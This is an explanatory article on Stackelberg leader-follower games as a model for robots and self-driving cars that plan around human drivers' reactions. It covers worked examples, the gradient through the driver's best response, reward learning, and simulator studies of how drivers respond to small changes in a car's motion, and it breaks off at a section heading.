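# Stackelberg games as a model of robots that shape human responses, and what happens when the human's reward is unknown

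## The leader-follower game and what it means for a robot to influence a person

In a Stackelberg game, one decision-maker, the leader, commits to an action first, and another, the follower, responds to it. Researchers in human-robot interaction use this model to plan for robots that share space with people. The robot is the leader and the person is the follower, so the robot chooses an action by predicting how the person would react to each option. The standard example is a self-driving car that edges into a busy lane so that the driver behind it slows down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner of this kind in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. The model relies on assumptions about what the person sees, wants and does.

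### Why it can pay to move first

In a two-player game, each player has a set of actions and a reward function, which is a numerical score of outcomes that we assume the player is trying to maximise. The two reward functions can differ. For example, a driver may be trying to get home while a robot car is trying to merge into the lane, though both are trying to avoid a crash. Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, so each needs some idea of what the other will do to choose well.

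A player's best response is the action that earns them the highest reward given the other player's action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player would gain by changing their action alone. It is the usual prediction when players choose at the same time.

The leader-follower game comes from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg published *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (translated in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*), a study of markets between free competition and monopoly. Much of it concerns duopoly, a market with two sellers, which Augustin Cournot had analysed in 1838. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one firm can fix its output first, its best choice is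 to sell 6 units, and the other firm's best response is to sell 3. The price drops to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The leader gains because its larger output leads the follower to produce less.

When von Stackelberg's book appeared in English, the economist Eric Maskin remarked that its model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one from every point the game might reach, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

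A smaller example isolates the mechanism. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses it to explain the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's reward and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. It earns the leader 1 instead of 0 if the follower plays Left, and 3 instead of 2 if the follower plays Right. The follower can see this and plays Left. Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player one point.

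If the leader commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader gets 2. Down is the worse row for the leader in both columns, but committing to it doubles the leader's reward because the follower switches from Left to Right. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a commitment that gives the leader the highest reward once the follower has responded, together with that response.

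Down and Right do not form a Nash equilibrium, because if the follower plays Right, the leader would rather switch to Up for a payoff of 3. The leader's commitment to Down therefore has to be absolute, and the follower has to see it before acting. Conitzer points out that stating an intention to play Down achieves nothing, since the follower will expect the leader to back out and will play Left anyway. On a road, a turn signal resembles such a statement, while a front wheel already over the lane marking is closer to a commitment.

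Moving first can also hurt the leader. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who commits to Rock loses to Paper. The leader avoids this harm if it can commit to a mixed strategy, meaning a lottery over actions whose odds the follower knows but whose draw the follower cannot see in advance. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are then, as a set, at least as high as those from simultaneous play. A robot that commits to one definite path does not randomize, but it keeps this guarantee when the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, because it could commit to its own part of that equilibrium. A drone trying to catch someone who is trying to dodge it is playing a game closer to Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has no such equilibrium.

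### When the follower has several equally good responses

When the leader commits to a lottery over its actions, its payoff can depend on how the follower breaks a tie. Suppose the leader in the table commits to playing Up with probability *p* and Down otherwise. The follower then earns *p* on average from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it plays Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader's average payoff is then 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. At *p* = 0.49 the leader earns 2.49, more than the 2 it would earn by committing to Down. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the leader earns 2.5 if the follower plays Right but only 0.5 if it plays Left.

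Game theorists settle such ties by convention. Under the optimistic convention, which defines what the literature calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks whichever of the equally good responses suits the leader best. The pessimistic or weak convention has the follower pick the one that suits the leader worst. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, writes the leader's value under each as

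$$V^{+}=\max_{x}\;\max_{y\in BR(x)}U_L(x,y),\qquad V^{-}=\sup_{x}\;\min_{y\in BR(x)}U_L(x,y),$$

where *x* is the leader's commitment, *BR*(*x*) is the set of the follower's best responses to it, *y* is one of those responses, and *U*<sub>L</sub> is the leader's reward. The second formula has a supremum (the level that rewards can approach) where the first has a maximum, because a pessimistic leader may have no best commitment at all. The table already shows this. A pessimistic leader prefers 0.499 to 0.49, and 0.4999 to 0.499, but at one half the reward collapses. Sinha proves that an optimistic equilibrium always exists, even when the players are averse to risk, and that a pessimistic one need not.

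*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) defends optimism in a footnote by noting that an indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing the action the leader prefers. A better defence is that the leader can usually break the tie with a small change in strategy. Lowering *p* slightly below one half makes Right strictly better for the follower and reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir showed that the optimistic and pessimistic values coincide in nearly all finite games.

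Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) showed the limits of that reassurance in *Pure or Unstable*. They proved that when both players' rewards are drawn at random, the leader's optimal commitment is, with probability one, either a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or a lottery at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Backing away from the tie gives the leader limited protection if the follower is a little careless. At *p* = 0.49, playing Left by mistake reduces the follower's reward by 0.02 and the leader's by 2.

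Robot planners that commit to one definite course of action are on the safer side of this divide. However, the theorem concerns finite games with random rewards, and traffic has many symmetries that can produce ties. For example, a driver may be equally willing to swerve left or right. A planner that counts on the driver swerving left is assuming, whether or not its designers noticed, that the tie will break that way.

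### The robot's planning problem

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, starts by describing the interaction between a robot and a person in its most general form, as a game over many time steps in which each has a reward function and neither necessarily knows the other's. Dragan gives three reasons not to predict the person's actions by assuming that he or she solves this whole game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot could not be sure which one the person was using. Third, people do not make day-to-day decisions this way. Faster computers would help only with the first problem.

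The crudest substitute assumes that the person shares the robot's objective. The robot then plans for both of them and carries out its own part. This can work if the robot keeps updating the plan. In an online experiment that Dragan describes, 234 people played route-planning puzzles with a robot partner, and teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan. But drivers do not share one goal, and a car that expected other drivers to follow its plan would be dangerous.

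The leader-follower model sits between these extremes. The person has his or her own reward function but takes the robot's behaviour as given and simply does the best thing in reply. Written out, this is one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}\;R_H(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H;\theta)$$

$$\mathbf{u}_R^{*}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\;R_R\big(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

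The symbols have these meanings:

- $s^0$ is the state at the start, for instance the positions and speeds of both cars.
- $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ are sequences of actions, one action per time step, for the robot and the human. In a car an action is a setting of steering and acceleration.
- $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the total rewards that the robot and the human collect over all the steps. Both depend on both sequences, because the two cars' movements together determine every later state.
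- $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the human's reward function, such as how much this driver minds a small gap.
- $\arg\max$ means "the choice that makes the following quantity as large as possible". A star marks the choice that does so.

The first line is the human model, which the robot uses to predict how the person will respond to any robot sequence. The predicted response is the human sequence that is best for the human against that robot sequence. The second line is the robot's choice. For each candidate sequence, the robot predicts the human's response, scores the resulting pair with its own reward function, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. In the table above, the robot predicts Left in response to Up and Right in response to Down, then compares its rewards of 1 and 2.

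These two lines rest on several assumptions. The person knows the robot's whole sequence and does not try to influence the robot in return. The robot knows θ. Since $\mathbf{u}_H^{*}$ is a fixed function, the same robot action from the same starting state always brings the same human reaction, which makes this a static human model. The notation also treats the best response as unique, so any rule for breaking ties is left unstated.

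Dragan's robots then carry out only the first action of the optimal sequence, observe the result, and plan again, which the theory of commitment does not provide for. The person in the model responds to a full plan that the robot may drop a moment later. Replanning is sensible because predictions of a person soon become inaccurate, but it makes the result an approximation to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a related result, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* that a leader who re-optimises a single stage of a plan in a game with many stages can lose the equilibrium, even when the calculation uses the correct long-run values for both players.

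### What counts as influence

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by comparing policies, where a policy is a rule that maps everything a player has observed so far to that player's next action. The robot starts with an initial policy and the human with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it gives the robot a higher expected total reward than its initial policy did and the human follows a policy different from the baseline when interacting with it. This is narrower than the everyday sense of influence, which covers any change in a person's behavior caused by the robot. In the paper's example, the robot is a car with the task of keeping a speeding driver to a safe speed. At first it stays in the right lane while the driver speeds along in the left. When it moves in front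 of the driver, the driver slows down and the robot's reward increases.

The definition applies only when each player's reward depends on what the other does. If the robot's reward doesn't depend on what the person does, the robot doesn't influence that person by this definition, however much it disturbs them.

The two conditions can both hold even when the robot's effect on a person is accidental. Suppose a delivery robot stops taking a detour and cuts across a plaza, which saves it a minute. A pedestrian who dislikes robots starts walking along the wall instead. The robot's reward has risen and the pedestrian's policy has changed, so both conditions hold, but the pedestrian's change didn't help the robot. Sagheb and colleagues clearly don't mean to include this case, since they describe influence as "intentional change" that helps the robot complete its task, but their formal conditions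 don't require the change in the person's policy to cause the robot's gain.

The link is easy to supply. Write $J(\pi_R,\pi_H)$ for the robot's expected total reward when robot policy $\pi_R$ meets human policy $\pi_H$. Let $\pi_R'$ be the robot's new policy, $\pi_H^0$ the human's baseline and $\pi_H'$ what the human does now. The extra requirement is

$$J(\pi_R',\pi_H')>J(\pi_R',\pi_H^0),$$

which says that the robot's new policy earns more with the changed human than it would have earned with the unchanged one. The robot in the plaza fails this test, because it saves its minute wherever the pedestrian walks. The merging car passes, because its manoeuvre would go badly if the driver kept up the old speed. Influence in this sense is robot behaviour that changes what the person does in a way that raises the robot's own reward.

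Even the stricter version of the definition counts some lucky accidents as influence, such as when a car swerves because of a faulty sensor and happens to gain a gap when the next driver brakes. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier definition that would exclude this case, because it requires influential actions to emerge as part of the robot's optimal policy. However, that definition would again count the plaza robot, whose shortcut is optimal. The difference is small for robots that plan by the nested optimisation, because these robots choose their actions partly for the reactions that their human model predicts.

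A case is easier to judge when the person's behaviour changes in a way that does not help the robot. Suppose the car edges into the lane and the driver speeds up to close the gap. The driver's behaviour has changed, but the robot is worse off than if it had stayed put, so the attempt was not influential. Other researchers have measured influence by any departure from what the person would otherwise have done. The 2025 framework does not use that measure, on the ground that not every departure is meaningful. Whether a change counts as influence therefore depends on the robot's reward function. If the car's task had been to make traffic flow faster, the same acceleration could have counted as influence. The conditions do not include the person's own reward, so whether influence benefits the person is a separate question.

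The word "policy" in the second condition also needs care. Suppose a driver has followed the same rule for years, braking when a car cuts in and otherwise carrying on. When the robot cuts in, the driver brakes, which is a new action under the same rule. Read literally, the second condition would then fail, and it would fail for every person who behaves as the nested optimisation assumes, since $\mathbf{u}_H^{*}$ is such a fixed rule. Sagheb and colleagues nevertheless treat planners that use this optimisation as influential, so the condition makes sense only if it covers changes in what the person does as well as changes in the rule. The two readings give much the same result over a single merge but differ over many meetings, because a person who revises the rule may stop braking.

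### Where the human's reward function comes from

The nested optimisation needs the human's reward function, which can't be observed directly. Researchers usually estimate it with inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person's observed behaviour was roughly optimal for that reward function. Dragan's group estimated the drivers' reward function this way before its autonomous car interacted with anyone. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps. Typically, one step predicts how a person with the currently estimated reward would behave, and the other adjusts the estimate so that the recorded behaviour scores better by comparison. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, argued that a reward function often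 describes behaviour much more compactly than a rule for every situation. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An observer who sees the follower in the table answer Up with Left and Down with Right learns which response the follower prefers in each row. But rewards of 10 and 0 would have produced the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0, and a follower indifferent to the outcome might have made them too.

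Real behaviour also contains mistakes, and a model that expects perfect choices cannot account for a single bad one. Roboticists therefore usually assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: a person picks better actions more often, with probability rising exponentially in their reward. In the notation above,

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H\mid s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,R_H(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H;\theta)\big),$$

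where β, the rationality parameter, runs from zero, which means random choice, towards infinity, which means perfect choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification. Assume only that the person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount, and pick the probability distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy). The result is this formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. The argument shows that the formula is a modest guess, which is different from showing that people behave this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limits. One known oddity comes from the axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce on which the formula rests. Offered two equally good routes, the modelled person takes each half the time; add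 a near-copy of the right-hand route and the share going right jumps to two thirds. *LESS is More* (2020) proposed a replacement designed for trajectories, a setting where near-copies are everywhere. The original remained the standard model in 2026, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

The noise can change what the leader should do. With β = 1, the follower in the table picks the better response 73 per cent of the time. Committing to Down then earns the leader 1.46 on average and committing to Up earns 1.54, so Down loses its advantage. With β = 3, the follower picks the better response 95 per cent of the time, and Down earns 1.91 to Up's 1.09. The two commitments earn the same at a β of about 1.1, where the follower picks the better response 75 per cent of the time. Observing the follower's choices cannot fully separate the noise from the size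 of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

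## How planning around the human's reaction produces influence

A leader with two rows to choose from can predict the follower's response to each and compare the results. A car's planner can't compare every option this way, because steering and acceleration vary continuously and a plan covers several time steps. Sadigh and colleagues therefore treated the human driver's predicted response as a smooth function of the robot's plan. The planner can then calculate how a small change in the plan would change the response, and this calculation leads the robot to edge in front of people.

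### Learning what drivers want

The planner first needs a reward function for the driver. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how the group obtained one. People drove in a simulator, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm fitted a reward function to the recordings. The function is a weighted sum added up over the time steps:

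$$R_H=\sum_{t}\theta^{\top}\phi(s^t,u_R^t,u_H^t)$$

Here φ is a list of measurements, called features, such as the distance to the edge of the road, and θ lists their weights. Slides by Sastry (2017), in *FORCES*, show features for road boundaries, staying inside a lane and avoiding other vehicles. Researchers choose the features by hand and the algorithm estimates only the weights, so the model cannot represent motives the researchers left out, such as the annoyance that leads a driver to close a gap.

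The fitting step assumes noisy rationality. To turn exponentials of reward into probabilities, the algorithm has to divide by their sum over everything the driver could have done. That sum is an integral over all possible sequences of steering and acceleration, and it has no exact formula. Sastry's slides cite a shortcut that Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun published in 2012, which approximates the reward near the recorded driving by a quadratic. The log-probability then becomes

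$$\log P\approx \tfrac12\,g^{\top}M^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log\det(-M)+\text{constant},$$

where *g* is the gradient of the driver's reward with respect to the driver's own actions and *M* is the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the recorded driving. The first term is never positive. It reaches zero when the recorded driving sits exactly at a peak of the reward, so it favours weights under which the driver could not have gained from a small change. On its own it would also accept a reward function that is zero everywhere, since a driver who cares about nothing is always at a peak. The second term rules that out, because it rewards weights under which the peak is sharp and a different choice would have cost the driver something.

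A poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives a noisy formula for learning the weights and a noise-free best response for predicting what the human will do. The robot therefore plans for the single most likely reaction, even though the learning step assumed that people sometimes react otherwise.

### A system the robot controls only in part

The cars' next positions and speeds depend on what both drivers do, but the robot controls only its own steering and acceleration. Engineers call such a system underactuated, meaning that it has fewer independent controls than ways of moving. In a crane, for example, the motor drives the trolley, while the load swings freely from a cable. A skilled operator can still put the load where it should go by moving the trolley in a way that accounts for the swing.

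Sadigh and colleagues modeled the human-driven car as part of a system that the robot can control indirectly. If the driver always plays the best response $\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R)$, the robot can substitute that function into the equations of motion, and the movement of both cars then depends only on the robot's actions. The robot can therefore control the other car as far as the driver's reward function allows. It would not have this control if it treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

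The same structure works when the robot and the person want the same thing. Dragan describes a task in which a robot hands a person an object, such as a mug, to set down on a shelf. People tend to take the mug in whatever way is most comfortable at the handover, which can leave them with a twisted arm when they reach the shelf. The robot cannot choose the person's grip, so it looks for a way to hold out the mug that makes the most comfortable grip at the handover comfortable at the shelf too. The robot models the person as looking only one step ahead and plans the handover to make up for that.

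### The merging example

A small calculation with two numbers shows the mechanism at work. A robot car wants to enter a lane in front of a human driver. It chooses *r*, how far it moves into the lane, between 0 (not at all) and 1 (completely). The driver then chooses *b*, how much to give way. The driver's reward is

$$R_H=-b^2-\theta(r-b)^2.$$

The first term is the cost of giving way. The difference *r* − *b* is the part of the robot's intrusion for which the driver has not made room, so the second term is the cost of a small gap, and θ is how much this driver minds it. The robot's reward is

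$$R_R=2r-4(r-b)^2,$$

which pays for progress into the lane and charges for the same small gap.

To find the driver's best response, set the derivative of $R_H$ with respect to *b* to zero. This gives −2*b* + 2θ(*r* − *b*) = 0, and so

$$b^{*}(r)=\frac{\theta r}{1+\theta}.$$

With θ = 1, the driver gives way by half of whatever the robot takes. The robot can substitute *b* = *r*/2 into its own reward, which becomes 2*r* − *r*² and increases until *r* = 1. As the leader, the robot therefore moves fully into the lane, the driver gives way by 0.5, and the robot earns a reward of 1.

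A robot that predicts no reaction instead sets *b* = 0 in its reward and maximises 2*r* − 4*r*². This gives *r* = 0.25 and a predicted reward of 0.25. But the driver gives way by 0.125, so the robot's actual reward is 0.44. Because the robot ignores the driver's reaction when planning, it benefits from its influence only by accident and misses a larger move that would have more than doubled its reward.

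If the robot could also set *b*, it would choose *r* = 1 and *b* = 1 and get a reward of 2. It gets only 1 because it controls the driver indirectly. The driver stops at *b* = 0.5 because giving way further would reduce the driver's reward more than the wider gap would increase it.

The leader's gain leaves the driver worse off. The driver's reward is −0.03 when the robot takes a quarter of the lane and −0.5 when it takes the whole lane. The leader uses the driver's reward only to predict *b*, so it does not count this loss against the plan.

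### The gradient through the driver's best response

In the merging example, algebra gives the driver's response directly. With real car dynamics no such formula exists, and the planner has to find good plans by repeated improvement. It starts from some plan, computes the direction in which its reward rises fastest, takes a step that way and repeats. That direction has two parts, by the chain rule:

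$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^{*}}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The first part is the direct effect of changing the plan while the driver's actions stay fixed. The second is the effect through the driver, which is how much the robot gains when the driver's actions change, multiplied by how much those actions change when the plan does.

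The last factor looks hard to obtain, since $\mathbf{u}_H^{*}$ is the output of an optimisation. But at the driver's optimum the driver's reward is flat in the driver's own actions, whatever the robot does:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)=0$$

This equation holds for every robot plan, so its derivative with respect to the plan must also be zero. Differentiating both places where $\mathbf{u}_R$ appears gives

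$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^{*}}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}=0,$$

and solving for the unknown factor gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^{*}}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

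The planner needs only second derivatives of a reward function it already has. The mixed derivative on the right measures how much the robot's movement changes what the driver gains from, say, braking a little harder. If it is zero, nothing the robot does alters the driver's best choice. The matrix in brackets is *M* from the learning step, evaluated at the predicted response. A driver with a sharply peaked reward strongly prefers one way of driving, so the same mixed derivative produces a smaller shift. Doubling the driver's whole reward function doesn't change the driver's response, because the factor of two cancels.

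In the merging example, the mixed derivative is 2θ and the second derivative is −2(1 + θ), so the formula gives θ/(1 + θ), which matches the direct solution. With θ = 1, the two parts of the robot's gradient are as follows.

| Robot's move *r* | Driver's response *b* | Direct part | Part through the driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
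| 0.75 | 0.375 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Past the halfway point, the direct part of the gradient is negative, so the robot would lose reward by going further if the driver's response stayed fixed. It goes further only because each additional bit of intrusion makes the driver give more room, and that gain outweighs the loss until the robot is fully in the lane. The robot that predicts *b* = 0 has only the direct part, which under that prediction is already zero at *r* = 0.25, so it stops there. The two robots have the same reward function and differ only in whether they account for the driver's reaction. Neither has a rule about signalling or a term that rewards assertiveness.

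For a real car, the driver's response to changes in the robot's plan is a matrix. If the robot's and driver's plans each have five steps, with steering and acceleration at each step, then each plan has ten numbers and the matrix has a hundred entries. One entry is how much the driver's braking at the second step would change if the robot steered differently at the fourth. It can be nonzero because the modelled driver knows the robot's whole plan and can react to a movement before the robot makes it.

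The formula holds only when the driver's best response lies strictly inside the range of possible actions. Someone who is already braking as hard as the car allows cannot brake harder, so the true derivative is zero there and the formula would overstate the robot's influence. The formula also describes only small adjustments. A driver who sees a car drifting into the lane might either speed up and pass or drop back and let it in, and the reward function can have a separate peak for each. The derivative describes how one peak moves but not when the driver will switch to the other. A planner that starts from the prediction that the driver will pass may therefore never find the firmer move that would make the driver drop back.

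Each step in improving the robot's plan also requires solving the driver's problem again. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the method's additional complexity to this nesting of one optimisation inside another. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) extended the approach to whole roads, with each autonomous car accounting for its influence on a single human driver and treating everyone else's actions as fixed.

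### Acting and replanning

On the road, the planner uses the gradient to improve a short plan until no small change makes it better. The robot then carries out the first action, and the planner replans from the cars' new positions and speeds. This cycle is model predictive control.

When the weights θ are learned in advance, replanning updates the robot's information about where the cars are but not its model of the driver. Suppose the robot begins to move over, expecting the driver to brake, and the driver keeps going. At the next measurement the cars are closer together than the robot predicted. If its reward function penalises near-collisions heavily enough, the robot will pull back. But θ has not changed, so the robot still predicts that this driver gives way as readily as before, and it may try the same move again a moment later. A longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that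 coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also has the robot estimate the weights while driving and choose some actions in order to learn them faster.

### The behaviours that emerged

In the best-known result, a robot car merges into a human driver's lane. The poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that a robot that treated the driver as a moving obstacle planned conservatively and pulled in behind. A robot with a learned model of the driver pulled in ahead because it predicted that the driver would brake. In another scenario, the robot placed itself across two lanes, and the driver moved to a third. At an intersection where both cars had stopped, the robot reversed slightly, and the driver went first.

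The modelled driver's reward function includes a feature for avoiding other vehicles, so when the robot backs away and makes crossing safer, the driver's best response changes from waiting to going. The optimiser selects the reversing manoeuvre because it produces that change. Reversing also looks like a courteous gesture, and Dragan remarks that it effectively signals to the driver, but the modelled driver does not interpret gestures. A real driver might go because crossing is safer, or might take the movement to mean "after you". Either response would count as a success for the planner, although the model does not include the second interpretation.

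Sadigh and colleagues stress that these behaviours arise from the optimisation "without relying on hand-coded signaling strategies". That is accurate about the manoeuvres but less true of the goals. At the intersection, the designers rewarded the robot for making the human cross first, as Sastry notes on the slide that shows the manoeuvre. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* likewise describes getting a person to switch lanes as a specific effect that the robot can target. Influence appears without being specified only when the robot acts to reach its own goal sooner, as in the merging example, where the reward function rewards progress and includes no term for braking.

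This makes the method flexible, since a designer can change the reward and let the optimiser find the manoeuvre. The road-capacity researchers, for example, first worked out which arrangement of human-driven and autonomous cars would let a road carry the most traffic. They then proposed reward functions that would lead the autonomous cars to create that arrangement, partly by getting human drivers to move.

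### The simulator study

All of this depends on real drivers reacting roughly as the learned model predicts. Sadigh and colleagues tested that by having people drive the human car in a simulator. They compared how much reward the robot car collected when it planned with the learned driver model and when it treated the person as a moving obstacle. Dragan, who took part in the work, reports that the robot collected significantly more with the driver model. Sadigh plots the participants' paths in a lane change under both kinds of planning, alongside the path of the simulated driver on whom the robot based its predictions.

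The result supports the claim that people's reactions are predictable enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence for the leader-follower game in particular, because the competing planner predicted no reaction, and a robot with some other model of how drivers respond might have beaten it too. The comparison also measured performance by the robot's own reward. In the merging example, a robot can gain 0.56 on that measure while the driver loses 0.47, so the merge would count as a success if only the robot's reward were recorded.

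Other researchers have raised both points. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, wrote that work on such controllers had "at best demonstrated the feasibility" of using them with real people, without rigorous behavioural experiments. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) objects that evaluations have largely overlooked the human driver's experience of the encounter. It proposes adding measures such as perceived safety and using encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.

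### Do drivers respond to small changes in a car's motion?

Zgonnikov and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran an experiment that isolates the human's response from the robot's planning. Their automated car followed a script, which let the researchers measure exactly how drivers respond to a given movement. They could then check whether the response changes with the car's movement in the direction and by the amount a planner would need.

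In a simulator, 19 licensed drivers aged 22 to 28 repeatedly chose whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car that had the right of way or wait. Each time, a truck blocked the driver's view, then pulled off to reveal the car 80 metres away, with nobody in its front seats. The car was travelling at either 17.8 or 14.5 metres per second, which put it 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from the junction. A quarter of a second later, it began one of five manoeuvres. These included a deceleration nudge, in which it slowed by 4 metres per second over one second and regained its speed over the next, and an acceleration nudge, which was the reverse. In the long versions, it braked or accelerated for the full two seconds and kept the new speed. Each driver met every combination of manoeuvre and starting speed 20 times in random order, which gave 3,800 decisions in total.

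The table gives each manoeuvre's coefficient in the study's logistic regression. A positive coefficient means drivers turned more often than when the car held its speed. The percentages follow from those coefficients for a driver with an average tendency to turn.

| Manoeuvre | Coefficient | Chance of turning, car 4.5 s away | Chance of turning, car 5.5 s away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | −0.78 | 13% | 48% |
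| Acceleration nudge | −0.13 (not significant) | 22% | 64% |
| Constant speed | 0 | 25% | 67% |
| Deceleration nudge | 0.50 | 35% | 77% |
| Long deceleration | 1.50 | 60% | 90% |

Briefly slowing down raised a driver's chance of turning by about ten percentage points. Briefly speeding up had no detectable effect, and given the standard error of 0.14, an effect as large as that of slowing down is unlikely.

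The nudge gave drivers more room, although its name suggests a message with little physical substance. A car that loses 4 metres per second and regains it over two seconds ends up 4 metres behind where it would have been, so it reaches the junction 0.22 to 0.28 seconds later. In the same regression, each additional second of initial distance in time added 1.82 to the coefficient, so a delay of that length would be worth 0.4 to 0.5, close to the whole effect of the nudge.

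The researchers' model of the decision is also consistent with the assumption in Sadigh and colleagues' planner that a robot influences people by changing the physical situation they face. It is a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The version that best balanced fit against complexity took its evidence from the oncoming car's distance and time to arrival, and adding the car's acceleration as a separate cue did not improve it. The researchers fitted the model without any data from the two nudges, and it still reproduced the main pattern of drivers' choices in both. However, it predicted that drivers who waited after a deceleration nudge would take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer to decide than they did.

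The timing fits the planner's assumptions less well. In the trials where the researchers could time the decision, drivers who turned took about 0.6 seconds on average to decide, but the nudging car did not start speeding up again until 1.25 seconds. Many drivers had therefore decided while the car was still slowing. The nested optimisation assumes a follower who knows the robot's whole plan and would have allowed for the later acceleration. The best-fitting model also started two thirds of the way towards the decision to turn, before the driver had taken in any evidence about the car. The researchers suggest that this bias may come from the instructions, which told participants to turn left in each of these trials.

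Stronger manoeuvres influenced drivers more but also confused them more. Participants could press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. The deceleration nudge roughly doubled the odds of a press, while long deceleration multiplied them by about 30, mostly when the driver had decided to wait. With long deceleration, drivers who turned also took a quarter of a second longer to decide than when the car held its speed. A planner whose reward has no term for confusing people would pick long deceleration, because it gets the most drivers to go.

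A merging car needs the opposite reaction, since the other driver has to hold back. In the Delft experiment, brief assertiveness did not achieve this, but accelerating for two full seconds did. In the faster condition, that took the car from 64 to 93 kilometres per hour as it approached a junction where somebody might be turning. Even then, a driver with an average tendency to turn would have gone in front of it 13 per cent of the time.

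## Whether the human really moves second

The automated car in the Delft experiment followed a script, so nothing a driver did could change its movements. Every participant was a follower by design. A planner that uses the nested optimisation assumes the same about drivers on an open road. The assumption has three parts:

- The driver sees the robot's whole plan, or predicts it correctly.
- The driver takes that plan as fixed.
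- The driver does not try to influence the robot in turn.

The model's developers knew it was a simplification. A chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the model as an approximate solution to a game in which each car influences the other.

The model may also describe lane changes. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, argue that the driver who wants to change lanes acts first, after considering how the others would react. The others then slow down to make room, keep their speed, or accelerate to prevent the change. In simulated traffic, their model produced proportions of crashes and near-crashes similar to those in records of everyday American driving. This comparison, which Yoo and Langari describe as qualitative, is weak evidence about the order of play, because a model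 with a different order might have matched the records too.

### What the driver can see

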